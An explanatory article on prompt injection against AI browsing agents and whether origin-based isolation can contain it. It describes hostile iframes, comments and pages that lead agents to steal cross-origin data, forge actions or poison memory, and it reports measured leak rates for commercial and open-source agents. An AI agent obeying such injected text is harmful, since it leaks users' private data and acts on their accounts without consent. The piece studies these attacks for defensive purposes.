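# Can origin-based isolation contain prompt injection in browsing agents?

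## What is an origin, and why does a browsing agent cross it?

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini in Chrome. Each puts an assistant in a web browser, where it can work with the same pages as the user, often under the same logins. Such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text or images on a page make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Since the 1990s, browsers have applied a rule to the code in web pages that keeps material from one "origin" away from material belonging to another. Origin-based isolation is a family of proposals to limit the damage from prompt injection by extending this rule to the agent.

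### Origins and sites

An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (http or https), the host name, and the port, a number that identifies one service on the server. Most addresses leave out the port, and the browser then assumes 80 for http and 443 for https. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the origin of a page *w* as *o(w)* = (scheme, host, port). Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match. The page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has the origin (http, www.example.com, 80), and Wang and colleagues compare four other addresses with it.

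| Address | Its origin | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | (http, www.example.com, 80) | Yes |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | (https, www.example.com, 443) | No, scheme and port differ |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | (http, example.com, 80) | No, host differs |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | (http, www.example.com, 8080) | No, port differs |

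The first row matches because the path, the part after the host name, doesn't count. Everything with the same scheme, host and port has the same origin, whoever wrote it, so a shop's price list and a stranger's review on the same site share one. The second row doesn't match, though most people would call it the same page, because someone who controls the network can alter a page sent over plain http, and the altered page should not be able to read the encrypted one. The third row doesn't match because host names are compared literally, and `example.com` and `www.example.com` are different strings. The fourth address may lead to a different program on the same machine, perhaps under someone else's control.

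A site is a coarser unit than an origin. It consists of the scheme and the registrable domain, which is the part of the name that a person or company can register (`example.com`, or `example.co.uk` where the registry hands out names under `co.uk`). It ignores subdomains and ports, so the third and fourth addresses in the table belong to the same site as the original page, while the https address does not. A company that runs `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` over https has one site and two origins. Browsers apply the same-origin policy by origin and several cookie rules by site.

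### What the same-origin policy blocks

The same-origin policy stops scripts, the programs a page supplies for the browser to run, from reading content that belongs to another origin. According to Wang and colleagues, when a page loads, the browser creates an execution context for its scripts and labels it with the page's origin. Data belonging to other pages carries the labels of their origins. When a script tries to access data, the browser compares the two labels and denies access unless they are the same. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user with a bank in one tab and an attacker's website in another. The attacker's scripts can't read or change the bank's page or access the bank's cookies.

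The same holds inside a single window. An iframe is a page embedded in another page, and many adverts and payment forms are iframes. Although the result looks like one page to the user, the browser treats the frame and the page around it as two origins, and neither can read the other.

The policy still allows many interactions between origins. A page may generally send requests to other origins, for instance by submitting a form. It may also embed their images, scripts and frames, but its own scripts can't read the contents of an embedded image or frame. Sites can agree to share data through exceptions that browser makers have added over the years. Only automated flows, which software performs without the user's involvement, can violate the policy. Wang and colleagues distinguish these from manual flows, such as a person copying text from one page and pasting it into another.

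Cookies make the freedom to send requests to other websites more dangerous. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, and the browser returns it with later requests to that website. After a login, the cookie usually identifies the user. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a request automatically carries the user's authority, whoever caused it. If the user has logged in to an email account, a page elsewhere on the web can trigger a request to the email provider that carries that login, although browsers now restrict this for some cookies. This is tolerable largely because the page that caused the request cannot read the reply, but a browsing agent can both send the request and read the reply.

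### One task, several origins

Suppose a user asks an agent to take the ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket at an online shop. The user is logged in to the shop and to email, although the task does not need email. The three origins are `https://recipes.example`, `https://shop.example` and `https://mail.example`.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's working loop observe-then-act. At each step, the agent observes the page and chooses its next action based on its context, until it has finished the task or needs the user. The context is everything the model can see when choosing: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and past observations and actions. An observation is typically either a screenshot or an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page in which buttons, fields and other elements have reference codes. To click a button,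 the model gives its code.

The agent's context initially holds only instructions. When the agent opens the recipe page, a snapshot of the page enters its context, containing the recipe, the readers' comments and perhaps the text of an advert in an iframe. The advert and the recipe belong to separate origins in the browser but can be neighbouring lines in the snapshot, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that products differ on whether the agent sees frames at all. The agent then goes to the shop. The browser attaches the shop's cookie, so the shop returns a personalised page with a delivery address, earlier orders and the last digits of a saved card. These details join the recipe page in the context. When the agent types "chickpeas" from the recipe into the shop's search box, it carries data from one origin to another.

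The browser's own check never applied, because no script from the recipe site tried to access the shop. The agent read both pages with roughly the browser's level of access, and its typing reached the shop much as the user's would have. In effect, the agent copied and pasted between the two sites, an action the same-origin policy has always left to the user.

It is much less clear whether the user performed the transfer. The user asked for the basket and approved no particular transfer. Sending the ingredient list is a cross-origin flow under any definition, and the agent can't do this job without it. Wang and colleagues treat the agent as an automated channel and want explicit approval before it writes data from one origin into a page of another. Zverev and colleagues start from tasks whose purpose is to move data between origins, such as collecting laptop specifications from several retailers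 into a note-taking app, and regard those flows as already authorised. This disagreement greatly affects what an isolation scheme should block.

An agent's context belongs to the current task, while its memory is what it stores and can retrieve in later tasks or conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly distinguish chat context, the visible text of the current chat, from chat history, the full record of the user's chats with the agent. Opening a new chat clears the chat context. An agent that can search its history may still be able to retrieve the delivery address a month after the chickpea order, while on a website the user hadn't heard of when placing it. Data from one origin can therefore reach another even if the two never shared a context.

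An agent can carry data across origins without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the current page and write the summary into a text box on it. If the page has another origin's content in an iframe, the agent may summarise everything visible, which passes information from the iframe to the surrounding page. They call this a passive violation and attribute it to the agent's unreliability.

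### Injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text or images in the context, and can mistake one for the other. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this through content that the agent reads rather than through the user's own request. Zverev and colleagues list three positions from which an attacker can reach a browsing agent: running a whole website, posting on an honest website as one of its users, or controlling a third-party iframe such as an advert. In the example, these could be a fraudulent recipe site, a comment below a genuine recipe, or the advert beside it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that an attacker who gains influence over a browsing agent can also use its ability to navigate, fill in forms, click and download.

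Wang and colleagues compare injected text to a script, since it makes the browser do things on the attacker's behalf. The comparison is useful up to a point. In cross-site scripting, the closest older attack, the attacker smuggles code into the victim's own website, where it runs under that website's origin, passes the label check and can read the site's data. An injection against an agent doesn't require the attacker to place anything on the shop's or the email provider's site. The attacker's text can stay on the attacker's own page, because the agent itself crosses from that page's origin to the others.

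An injection may work whether the agent visits the hostile page first or second. In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, the user first works with a page containing private data (the source) and then moves to a page containing an injection (the sink), while the data is still in the agent's history. In the recipe example, the hostile page comes first, but its text also stays in the context and may still influence the agent at the shop.

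Two kinds of harm can follow. One is a loss of confidentiality, as when the user's address passes from the shop to the recipe site, or the agent opens the email account, which the task doesn't require, and takes data from it. Zverev and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Chaikin and Sahib, in which malicious comments on Reddit led a real browsing agent to leak sensitive data from the user's logged-in sessions. The other is a loss of integrity, where untrusted content changes what the agent does under the user's account. For example, an advert on a shopping website might lead the agent to buy something with a saved card, even if no secret leaves the shop.

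Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 as that of a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a system billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. A browsing agent is a deputy with far more authority. Whoever wrote the comment under the recipe has no access to the user's email, but the agent does, through a cookie that works regardless of why the agent makes the request. Hardy proposed tying permission to each request, so that the compiler would write the debugging output with the user's authority and the billing record with its own. Many proposals to limit an agent by origin have the same aim, but a request to an agent is a sentence in English, which is much harder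 to turn into a list of permissions.

### Containment and prevention

Prevention aims to stop injections from succeeding. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, fine-tune them to separate instructions from data, and filter inputs and outputs. Containment assumes that an injection has succeeded and limits what it can reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner make this assumption and examine whether the software around the model still upholds the browser's guarantees. They argue that where it does not, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Zverev and colleagues test the worst case, in which the adversary chooses the model's output once untrusted content has entered its input. Better training therefore cannot improve the results of these tests, and only checks outside the model can.

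Models have become much harder to fool, and any case for containment has to account for that. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. These are strong results, but a user with an open email account might still want a second line of defence. Even if the 129 trials were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent,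 and real attackers adapt to what they find. A hostile comment on a popular page also gets a new chance to succeed with every agent that reads it. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31 percent, before safeguards engaged, for Anthropic's browser agent running the previous Opus model. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared four developers and listed a browser injection test only for Anthropic; OpenAI had published an injection test for connectors, Meta one for general agent tasks, and Google none. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

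Origin-based isolation uses rules to limit what an attacker can do after content they control at one origin has steered an agent that read it. These rules can be judged by which other origins the agent can still read or act on, what can pass from those origins to a place where the attacker can see it, and how many of the user's ordinary tasks still work. The rules mainly use origin sets and origin labels. An origin set lists the origins that the agent may read from or act on during a task. An origin label is attached to data in the agent's context or memory and records the origins that the data came from.

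In the recipe example, an origin set containing only the recipe site and the shop would keep the agent out of the email account, even if an attacker fully controlled the agent. Labels are harder to use. The ingredients should pass from the recipe site to the shop and the delivery address should not pass back, but a simple check for equal origins would block both. Wang and colleagues have the browser stop and ask the user whenever the labels differ. Zverev and colleagues doubt that origins are the right unit. They argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is unnecessary, because legitimate tasks need cross-origin flows, and also insufficient, because an agent steered by an attacker could stay within the shop's origin and still post the user's private details in a public review there.

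## What do current browsing agents carry between origins?

Proposals for origin-based isolation assume that browsing agents carry data and influence between origins, and two studies from 2026 tested how much working products do this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven products by hand to see which boundaries each agent crosses. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to count how often agents leak private data from one origin to another, with and without an attacker. Several of the products have changed since these studies, and OpenAI has shut one down.

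### An audit of seven products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable versions of Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet in late January and early February 2026. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. Claude for Chrome is an extension that the user installs, while the other agents come built into their browsers. The settings were fairly permissive. Atlas could use the user's logins in Agent Mode, and Claude for Chrome could carry out its plans without asking for approval each time.

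The questions covered what an agent reads (embedded frames, other tabs, and hidden or off-screen text), what it does on a page, and what it keeps from a chat. To answer them, the researchers made simple web pages about the animals that a fictional Alice likes, with different animals in different places. For example, one page mentions cats and a frame inside it mentions horses, so an agent that reports that Alice likes horses has read the frame. The researchers served the frame once from the outer page's origin and once from another domain to see whether the agent treated the two differently.

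| Product | Reads cross-origin frames | Reads cross-origin tabs | Reads typed text | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks | Shares chat history across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | Yes |
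| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames from other origins. The remaining agents read no frames, even those from the page's own origin. So none of the products applied the same-origin policy to frames.

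Copilot read all open tabs without asking, while Brave, Gemini and Claude read the tabs that the user had added to the request. Only Comet distinguished tabs by origin, as the browser's same-origin policy would suggest. It read a second tab from the same origin but not one from a different origin. However, Comet also shared chat history across tabs, which largely undid this limit. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked it which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven that it had collected from past conversations and pages.

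Every agent saw pages as the logged-in user saw them, including personalised content. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the browser displayed as dots. These two agents must therefore have access to more than the visible image of the page, and they can leak text that the user has typed but not yet submitted.

Only Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside cross-origin frames. Such a script passes the browser's origin check, as in cross-site scripting. Roesner and Kohlbrenner regard this as the most dangerous capability an agent might have, and in an online FAQ updated on April 15, 2026, they warned users against Claude for Chrome in particular because of it. They also placed Atlas, Comet and Gemini on the riskier side, and described Brave, Edge and Firefox as having fewer features but stronger security.

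Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restricted products in the tests. However, the test pages are public, and the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

### "Does not" and "cannot"

A "no" in the table means that the agent did not do something when the researchers asked, not that it is unable to do it. The researchers recorded a "yes" if the behaviour occurred even once, and after a failure they tried at least three more times, each time in a new chat. They could still have missed some behaviours, because agents do not behave the same way every time. An agent that complied one time in three would fail four attempts in a row about 20 percent of the time.

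An agent may fail because the model's training leads it to refuse, or because the software around the model never gave it the content or the tool. The user can rely on the restriction during an attack only in the second case, because an injection can't make a model reveal text it hasn't received.

Firefox is the clearest example of software keeping frame content from the model. Its agent received information about a page only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button. This sent the model a prompt, visible to the user, that contained the outer page's text and no sign that any frames existed. Copilot may work similarly, since it consistently reported finding no frames, but the researchers could not see its input. It is less clear whether the software restricts Atlas without Agent Mode. Atlas sometimes included text from frames in its summaries in early experiments but never did in the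 final tests, so the model may have been what left the text out.

The same uncertainty affects the results on injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner opened a page that contained instructions for agents and asked each agent to follow them. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused, in some cases citing a rule against following instructions in web content. Atlas's compliance is rather weak evidence of vulnerability, because the user had explicitly asked it to obey the page, which an attack victim would not do. The refusals are also rather weak evidence of resistance, because the instructions were not disguised. The researchers therefore treat the refusals as evidence about one naive attempt and say little about how these products would respond to a skilled attacker.

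### Data theft, action forgery and memory poisoning

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe three attacks that these behaviours make possible. One is cross-origin data theft, in which content from one origin makes the agent copy data from another origin to where the attacker can read it. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a webmail page that carries a hostile advert in a frame. The agent reads the emails and the advert together, follows the advert's instructions and writes its summary into a form that the advertiser controls.

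The researchers carried out this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode using their own test pages. They showed that a frame can take content from the page around it, and that the outer page can take content from a frame. The first case is more worrying in practice, because an attacker's advert in a webmail page is already next to private data. The second is harder to exploit because many sites block other sites from framing them and browsers often withhold cookies from frames, so an attacker can seldom load a victim's logged-in bank page in a frame.

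Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for the attack. Each could read across the frame boundary and type the result into a page. The researchers had no injection that these agents would follow, but they did not set out to develop sophisticated ones. They showed that data theft works on Atlas and that little besides the model's own resistance prevents it on the other three products.

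Action forgery uses the user's authority at another origin, whether or not any data comes back. Text at origin A leads the agent to do something at origin B, such as submitting a form under the user's account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this possible on the same four products if an injection succeeds. They demonstrated part of it on Claude for Chrome, where instructions in a frame led the agent to alter the surrounding page with a script. The demonstration is incomplete because Claude first asked for confirmation and the user gave it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a later study, examines a more realistic form, in which text on one origin leads an agent to authorise access on another.

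Memory poisoning does not require injection. A false statement on one page enters the agent's chat history, and the agent later repeats it as an answer about something else. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a user visits a phishing site that imitates their bank and gives a false telephone number. The agent may well recognise the site as fake, but if the user asks for the bank's number a few weeks later, it may find the number in its history without the warning. The audit offers some support for this mechanism. When the researchers showed Atlas two tabs, named them and then asked about both, it sometimes answered with information from pages they had visited earlier. University of Washington staff publicised the results in April, and in their statement Roesner suggested that agents mix up origins because they revise and compress their memory.

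The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, although OpenAI's Atlas was the only product on which data theft had worked. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied, but the university's statement lists both Perplexity and OpenAI as having declined. OpenAI's reason suggests that it disagrees with the researchers about what the flaw is. If the flaw is a working injection, a report without a convincing one is incomplete. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think the flaw is that a successful injection at one origin gives the attacker access to the others, and their evidence for this doesn't depend on how the injection succeeds.

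### How often agents leak

SOPBench, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, supplies the rates that the audit lacks. It pairs ten categories of source page, where people keep private information, with five categories of sink page, where other people can read what the agent writes. The sources are portals for e-commerce, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, human resources, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, so the tests exposed no real person's data, though a few are saved copies of real pages.

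In each run, the user gives the agent an ordinary task on the source page and then another on the sink page, such as replying to a post. The sink page contains an injected instruction to reveal the private information from the first task. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the agent's text exactly matches the targeted information. This excludes partial leaks, so the rates are, if anything, somewhat low.

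The researchers tested three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two commercial ones (Comet and Atlas), which together used six language models. They ran each of the 50 source and sink pairs 100 times for every combination of open-source system and model, but only three times each on Comet and Atlas, because they had to operate those by hand.

Under hand-written injections, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 had violation rates ranging from 0.03, when human resources data could leak to a Reddit page, to 1.00 for most of the pairs that ended in a Google Form. Averaged over the ten sources, the published figures come to about 20 percent for Reddit, 54 percent for X and 98 percent for Google Forms. The rate may be higher for Google Forms partly because an attacker can own the whole form, but can only contribute a post or a comment on Reddit. Forms also normally ask for personal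 details, so the injected request may have looked less out of place there.

When the researchers used software to refine the injections over repeated attempts, the average rate rose from 20 to about 54 percent for Reddit and from 54 to 69 percent for X. On the saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 40 to 98 percent of runs under hand-written injections, which suggests that the synthetic pages were not unusually easy to attack.

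Leakage also depends on the software around the model. For insurance data and a Reddit sink, GPT-5.4 leaked in 81 percent of runs in SeeAct, an older system, and in 7 percent of runs in BrowserOS, a newer one. The gap was unusually large for this pair, but the older systems generally did worse. With GPT-5.4-mini, the leak rate exceeded 80 percent for 32 of the 50 pairs in SeeAct and 21 in BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer systems have stronger safeguards, and note that BrowserOS includes a warning about injections in its instructions to the model.

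Three runs per pair are too few to estimate how often a commercial product leaks for any single pair. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 9 and 99 percent. The totals are more informative. Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused to follow a page's instructions in the audit a few months earlier, but it followed other instructions in well over half of these runs. The injections differed, and the model behind Comet may have differed too, but the result supports Roesner and Kohlbrenner's caution about treating a refusal as an inability.

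### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also measured passive violations by asking the agent, for example, to summarise a page into its own text box. With no injection on any page, BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the outer page every time, across all three models and all nine pairs of source and sink.

This striking number comes from an unusual situation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that sites with private data often prevent other sites from framing them, so the arrangement should be uncommon on the real web. It is also debatable whether the agent did anything wrong, since the user asked for a summary of everything on the page, and that included the private data. The user may not have known that the frame belonged to a different origin, and a person without an agent could have made the same mistake by copying what was on the screen. The test does show that BrowserOS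 ignored the frame boundary when it wrote its summary.

When the agent instead visited the source and the sink one after the other, again without an injection, Wang and colleagues observed no leaks. The private data was still in the agent's history, but a normal task on the sink page gave the agent no reason to use it. In these tests, data moved only when the user's request covered it or an attacker asked for it. This is fairly good news for isolation schemes, which would have to interfere constantly if agents were always leaking data from one site to the next.

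### What the two designs can show

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit is broad, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could use the paths it found. A "yes" proves only that a path between origins existed in a product at the time, which is useful for deciding what a defence must cover.

SOPBench measures one path in detail, in which the agent always visits a private page before a hostile one. Its leak rates therefore apply to people who take the agent to a hostile page just after using it for something sensitive. They don't measure the chance that an ordinary browsing session ends in a leak.

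Neither study measured how often an injection makes an agent fetch data from an account that the task doesn't need, such as the email account in the recipe example. An origin set should help most in this case. In SOPBench, both pages belong to tasks that the user requested, so a set that lasted the whole session would contain both origins and allow the leak. A separate set for each task might not help either if the data from the first task stayed in the agent's history.

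Wang and colleagues measured these rates before Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, and that model's test results suggest that newer agents would follow fewer of the same injections. But the results for older models still show that nothing in the browser stopped the transfer once the model attempted it.

### Detecting hostile pages

If software could recognise an injection before the agent read it, the agent's later actions would need less restriction. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on 100 contaminated and 100 clean pages for each type of sink. WebSentinel, BrowseSafe and WARD are designed for browsing agents, while PromptArmor and DataSentinel are general tools. The table shows each detector's range across the five sink types.

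| Detector | Contaminated pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

No detector kept both missed attacks and false alarms low in every test. DataSentinel missed every contaminated X and Discord page. WebSentinel came closest on GitHub pages, where it missed no contaminated pages and flagged 6 percent of the clean ones. That false alarm rate would still be hard to tolerate, because if one page in a thousand were hostile, WebSentinel would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

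The clean pages in this comparison came from the real web, while SOPBench's contaminated pages are mostly synthetic. A detector might respond to that difference as well as to the injections, so the error rates could change on more closely matched pages. The detectors tested here are also research tools, and the companies' own may do better. Even a more accurate injection detector would not catch an agent that leaks data without an injection. SOPGuard, the defence Wang and colleagues propose, instead checks the origins of the data when the agent is about to write.

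### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has shut down Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the shutdown date and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. By October, International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) had reported that the shutdown was complete.

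The Chrome extension seems to reach across origins at least as freely as Atlas did. In the audit, Atlas in Agent Mode read only the tab it was working in. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since October 15 the extension has been able to gather information from all of the user's open tabs in Chat mode. In Work mode it can also fill in forms, send messages and download files, and the user's entire ChatGPT history is available beside the page. One of OpenAI's sample requests is to collect vendor details from several tabs into a comparison sheet, which is a cross-origin flow by design.

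OpenAI acknowledges some of the danger. Its developer documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes another way of working in Chrome, through an extension that may ask for permission to read and change data on all websites. Claude for Chrome also had access to every domain, which set it apart in the audit. OpenAI warns in the Codex documentation that the user's browsing history can enter the agent's context and that misleading page content makes the agent more likely to copy this data somewhere unintended. ChatGPT also has a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) reported in August that this browser now keeps the user's logins between sessions.

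Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, became generally available to paying users in August. To let it act without approval, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch on a setting that the product labelled high risk. According to Anthropic's safety advice, automatic approval is now the default in the side panel, but it differs from the earlier setting in that a separate model, called a classifier, compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Anthropic says some actions, such as making purchases and creating accounts, are off limits in every mode.

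Company tests suggest that these safeguards work well against known attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, without additional safeguards, 17.6 percent of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent succeeded against Opus 5. With the classifier and a set of probes that scan web content for injections, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes the successful attacks as low in severity.

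Those figures measure something different from the audit. The classifier checks whether an action fits the request. It may well catch an agent that sends an address to a recipe site, but it relies on judgement rather than a fixed rule about origins. Administrators of business accounts can impose something closer to such a rule by limiting the agent to approved domains. The audit found that Claude for Chrome did not save conversations to the user's account, but Anthropic now advertises that users can continue them in its desktop, mobile and web apps, so the extension is probably less private in this respect than it was when audited.

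The main change to Google's agent is that more people can use it. Auto Browse, the mode that lets Gemini act on pages, appeared in the middle of the audit. It reached Android phones in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and India in October (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). Users have to confirm certain sensitive actions, and Google's design also limits which origins the agent may use in a task. Perplexity has put browser control in Comet behind paid credits, as Cubbins (2026) reported in September in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. The charge may reduce the number of people exposed, but it doesn't change what the agent can read.

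In another security test, the firm LayerX induced six AI browsers and assistants, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, to send a user's credentials to an attacker, The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. LayerX had told the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Android Authority's summary of LayerX's account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without a fix. The test adds to the evidence that injections better than the audit's naive one could manipulate Comet and Claude's extension, although it predates the safeguards Anthropic introduced in August.

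Information can flow between origins without the agent copying any text. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models in 9,760 sessions and measured how much an agent's choices alone revealed to one site about a user's data on another, with no injection and the same-origin policy intact.

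## How was the same-origin policy loosened, and why?

Browsing agents carry data between origins mainly because people have tasks that span several websites. Web developers needed to share data between origins long before agents did. Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in the 1990s, when it added JavaScript to its browser, and developers and browser makers have made exceptions for legitimate sharing ever since. Their experience gives some idea of what would happen to a similar rule for agents.

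### Subdomains

A company may spread one product over several subdomains. In an example from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, a page at `parent.example.com` embeds a video player from `video.example.com`. The two have different origins, so neither can read or change the other. Browsers therefore let both pages set the `document.domain` property to `example.com`, and then treated them as one origin.

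Developers typically went wrong by giving more sites access to a page than they intended. On a shared hosting service, each customer may have a subdomain, and a customer who set `document.domain` to the service's domain opened the page to every other customer who did the same. The relaxed check also ignored port numbers. WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard, warns that an untrusted party running another server on the same machine could gain access this way.

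Removing the feature took years, although few pages used it. West (2020), an engineer at Google, proposed the removal when the feature appeared in roughly 0.4 percent of Chrome page views. Google planned to disable it by default in Chrome 106, postponed this to versions 109 and 112 for fear of breaking websites, and began the change with version 115 in 2023. In *Intent to Ship*, the public thread where Chrome's engineers debated the change, Vogelheim (2021) reported that usage had fallen from about 0.5 percent of page views in November 2021 to about 0.25 percent in September 2022. Vogelheim then opened 50 sample pages with the feature off and saw problems on three, which implied visible damage in about 0.015 percent of page views. A colleague replied that this was still about five times what the team usually accepted. Sites can still keep the feature by sending a header, and in September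 2026 WHATWG's standard still described it as "in the process of being removed".

### Data from other companies' servers

Developers also wanted to use data from servers they didn't run, but a page that sent a request to another origin could not read the reply. JSONP, a workaround from around 2005, used an older exception that lets a page load a script from any origin and run it as part of the page. The server wrapped its data in a short script, which the page ran to get the data. Willison (2005), in *JSON and Yahoo!'s JavaScript APIs*, called Yahoo!'s adoption of the technique a "Really Big Deal" because it opened nearly all of the company's web services to scripts anywhere on the web.

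*We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2018) describes two flaws in JSONP that careful programming could not fully remove. First, the page had to trust the server completely, because the server's reply ran as code before the page could inspect it. Second, the server itself had to check which website was making the request. If it didn't, any website could load the script in a logged-in user's browser and read that user's data.

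Browser makers replaced JSONP with cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which major browsers have supported since 2009. The browser attaches the requesting page's origin to the request. The server's reply includes the origin allowed to read it, and the browser lets the page read the reply only if that origin matches the page's own. For requests that an ordinary web form could not have produced, the browser asks the server for permission before sending the request.

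CORS is a better design than JSONP, but many websites configured it badly. Chen and colleagues examined 97 million subdomains of 50,000 popular websites and found 481,589 that used CORS. Of those, 27.5 percent were configured insecurely. The table shows how common several risky policies were. A subdomain can appear in more than one row.

| Policy | Subdomains | Share of those using CORS |
|---|---|---|
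| Trusts all subdomains of its own site | 84,327 | 17.5% |
| Uses https but trusts pages sent over plain http | 61,347 | 12.7% |
| Checks the requesting name incorrectly | 50,216 | 10.4% |
| Approves whichever origin asks | 15,902 | 3.3% |
| Tries to combine "any origin" with the user's login | 7,444 | 1.5% |

The design was part of the problem, because a reply can name one origin or allow any origin with a wildcard, but it can't list several. A website with three business partners therefore needs its own code to check each request, and that code is easy to get wrong. For example, some websites accepted any name that ended in the trusted name, including names a stranger could register.

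Browser makers foresaw the most dangerous setting and forbade the wildcard for requests that carry the user's login, so that it could expose only public data. Yet 8 of the 11 programming frameworks that Chen and colleagues examined got around this rule. When a developer asked for the forbidden combination, these frameworks approved each requesting origin by name, which let any website read the logged-in user's data. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) found that insecure patterns outnumbered secure ones in informal, human-written answers about CORS, and that the common answer was to allow every origin.

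WHATWG tightened CORS after Chen and colleagues reported their findings, for instance by limiting what a page could put in a request without permission. It rejected their preferred fix, asking the server's permission before every request whose contents a page can customise, because this might have broken existing websites.

### Messages between frames

A page and a frame inside it often need to exchange only a few facts, such as whether a payment went through. The `postMessage` function lets one send the other a message addressed to a particular origin. The browser attaches the sender's origin, and the receiving page's code determines how the message is handled. Neither page gains access to the rest of the other.

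The usual mistake with `postMessage` is that the receiving page acts on a message without checking who sent it. The browser reliably labels each message with its sender's origin but leaves the check to each website's programmers. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Son and colleagues of the 10,000 most popular websites, which found many of them vulnerable. Browser makers have kept `postMessage`, and both WHATWG and Google recommend it as the replacement for `document.domain`. A badly written receiver can still do damage, but it exposes only the functions that its developer connected to incoming messages.

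### Browser extensions

Ad blockers and password managers have to work on almost every website, so browsers let users install extensions that are exempt from the usual limits of the same-origin policy. An extension requests access to specific sites or to all of them. Once the user agrees, it can read and change pages on those sites as the logged-in user sees them.

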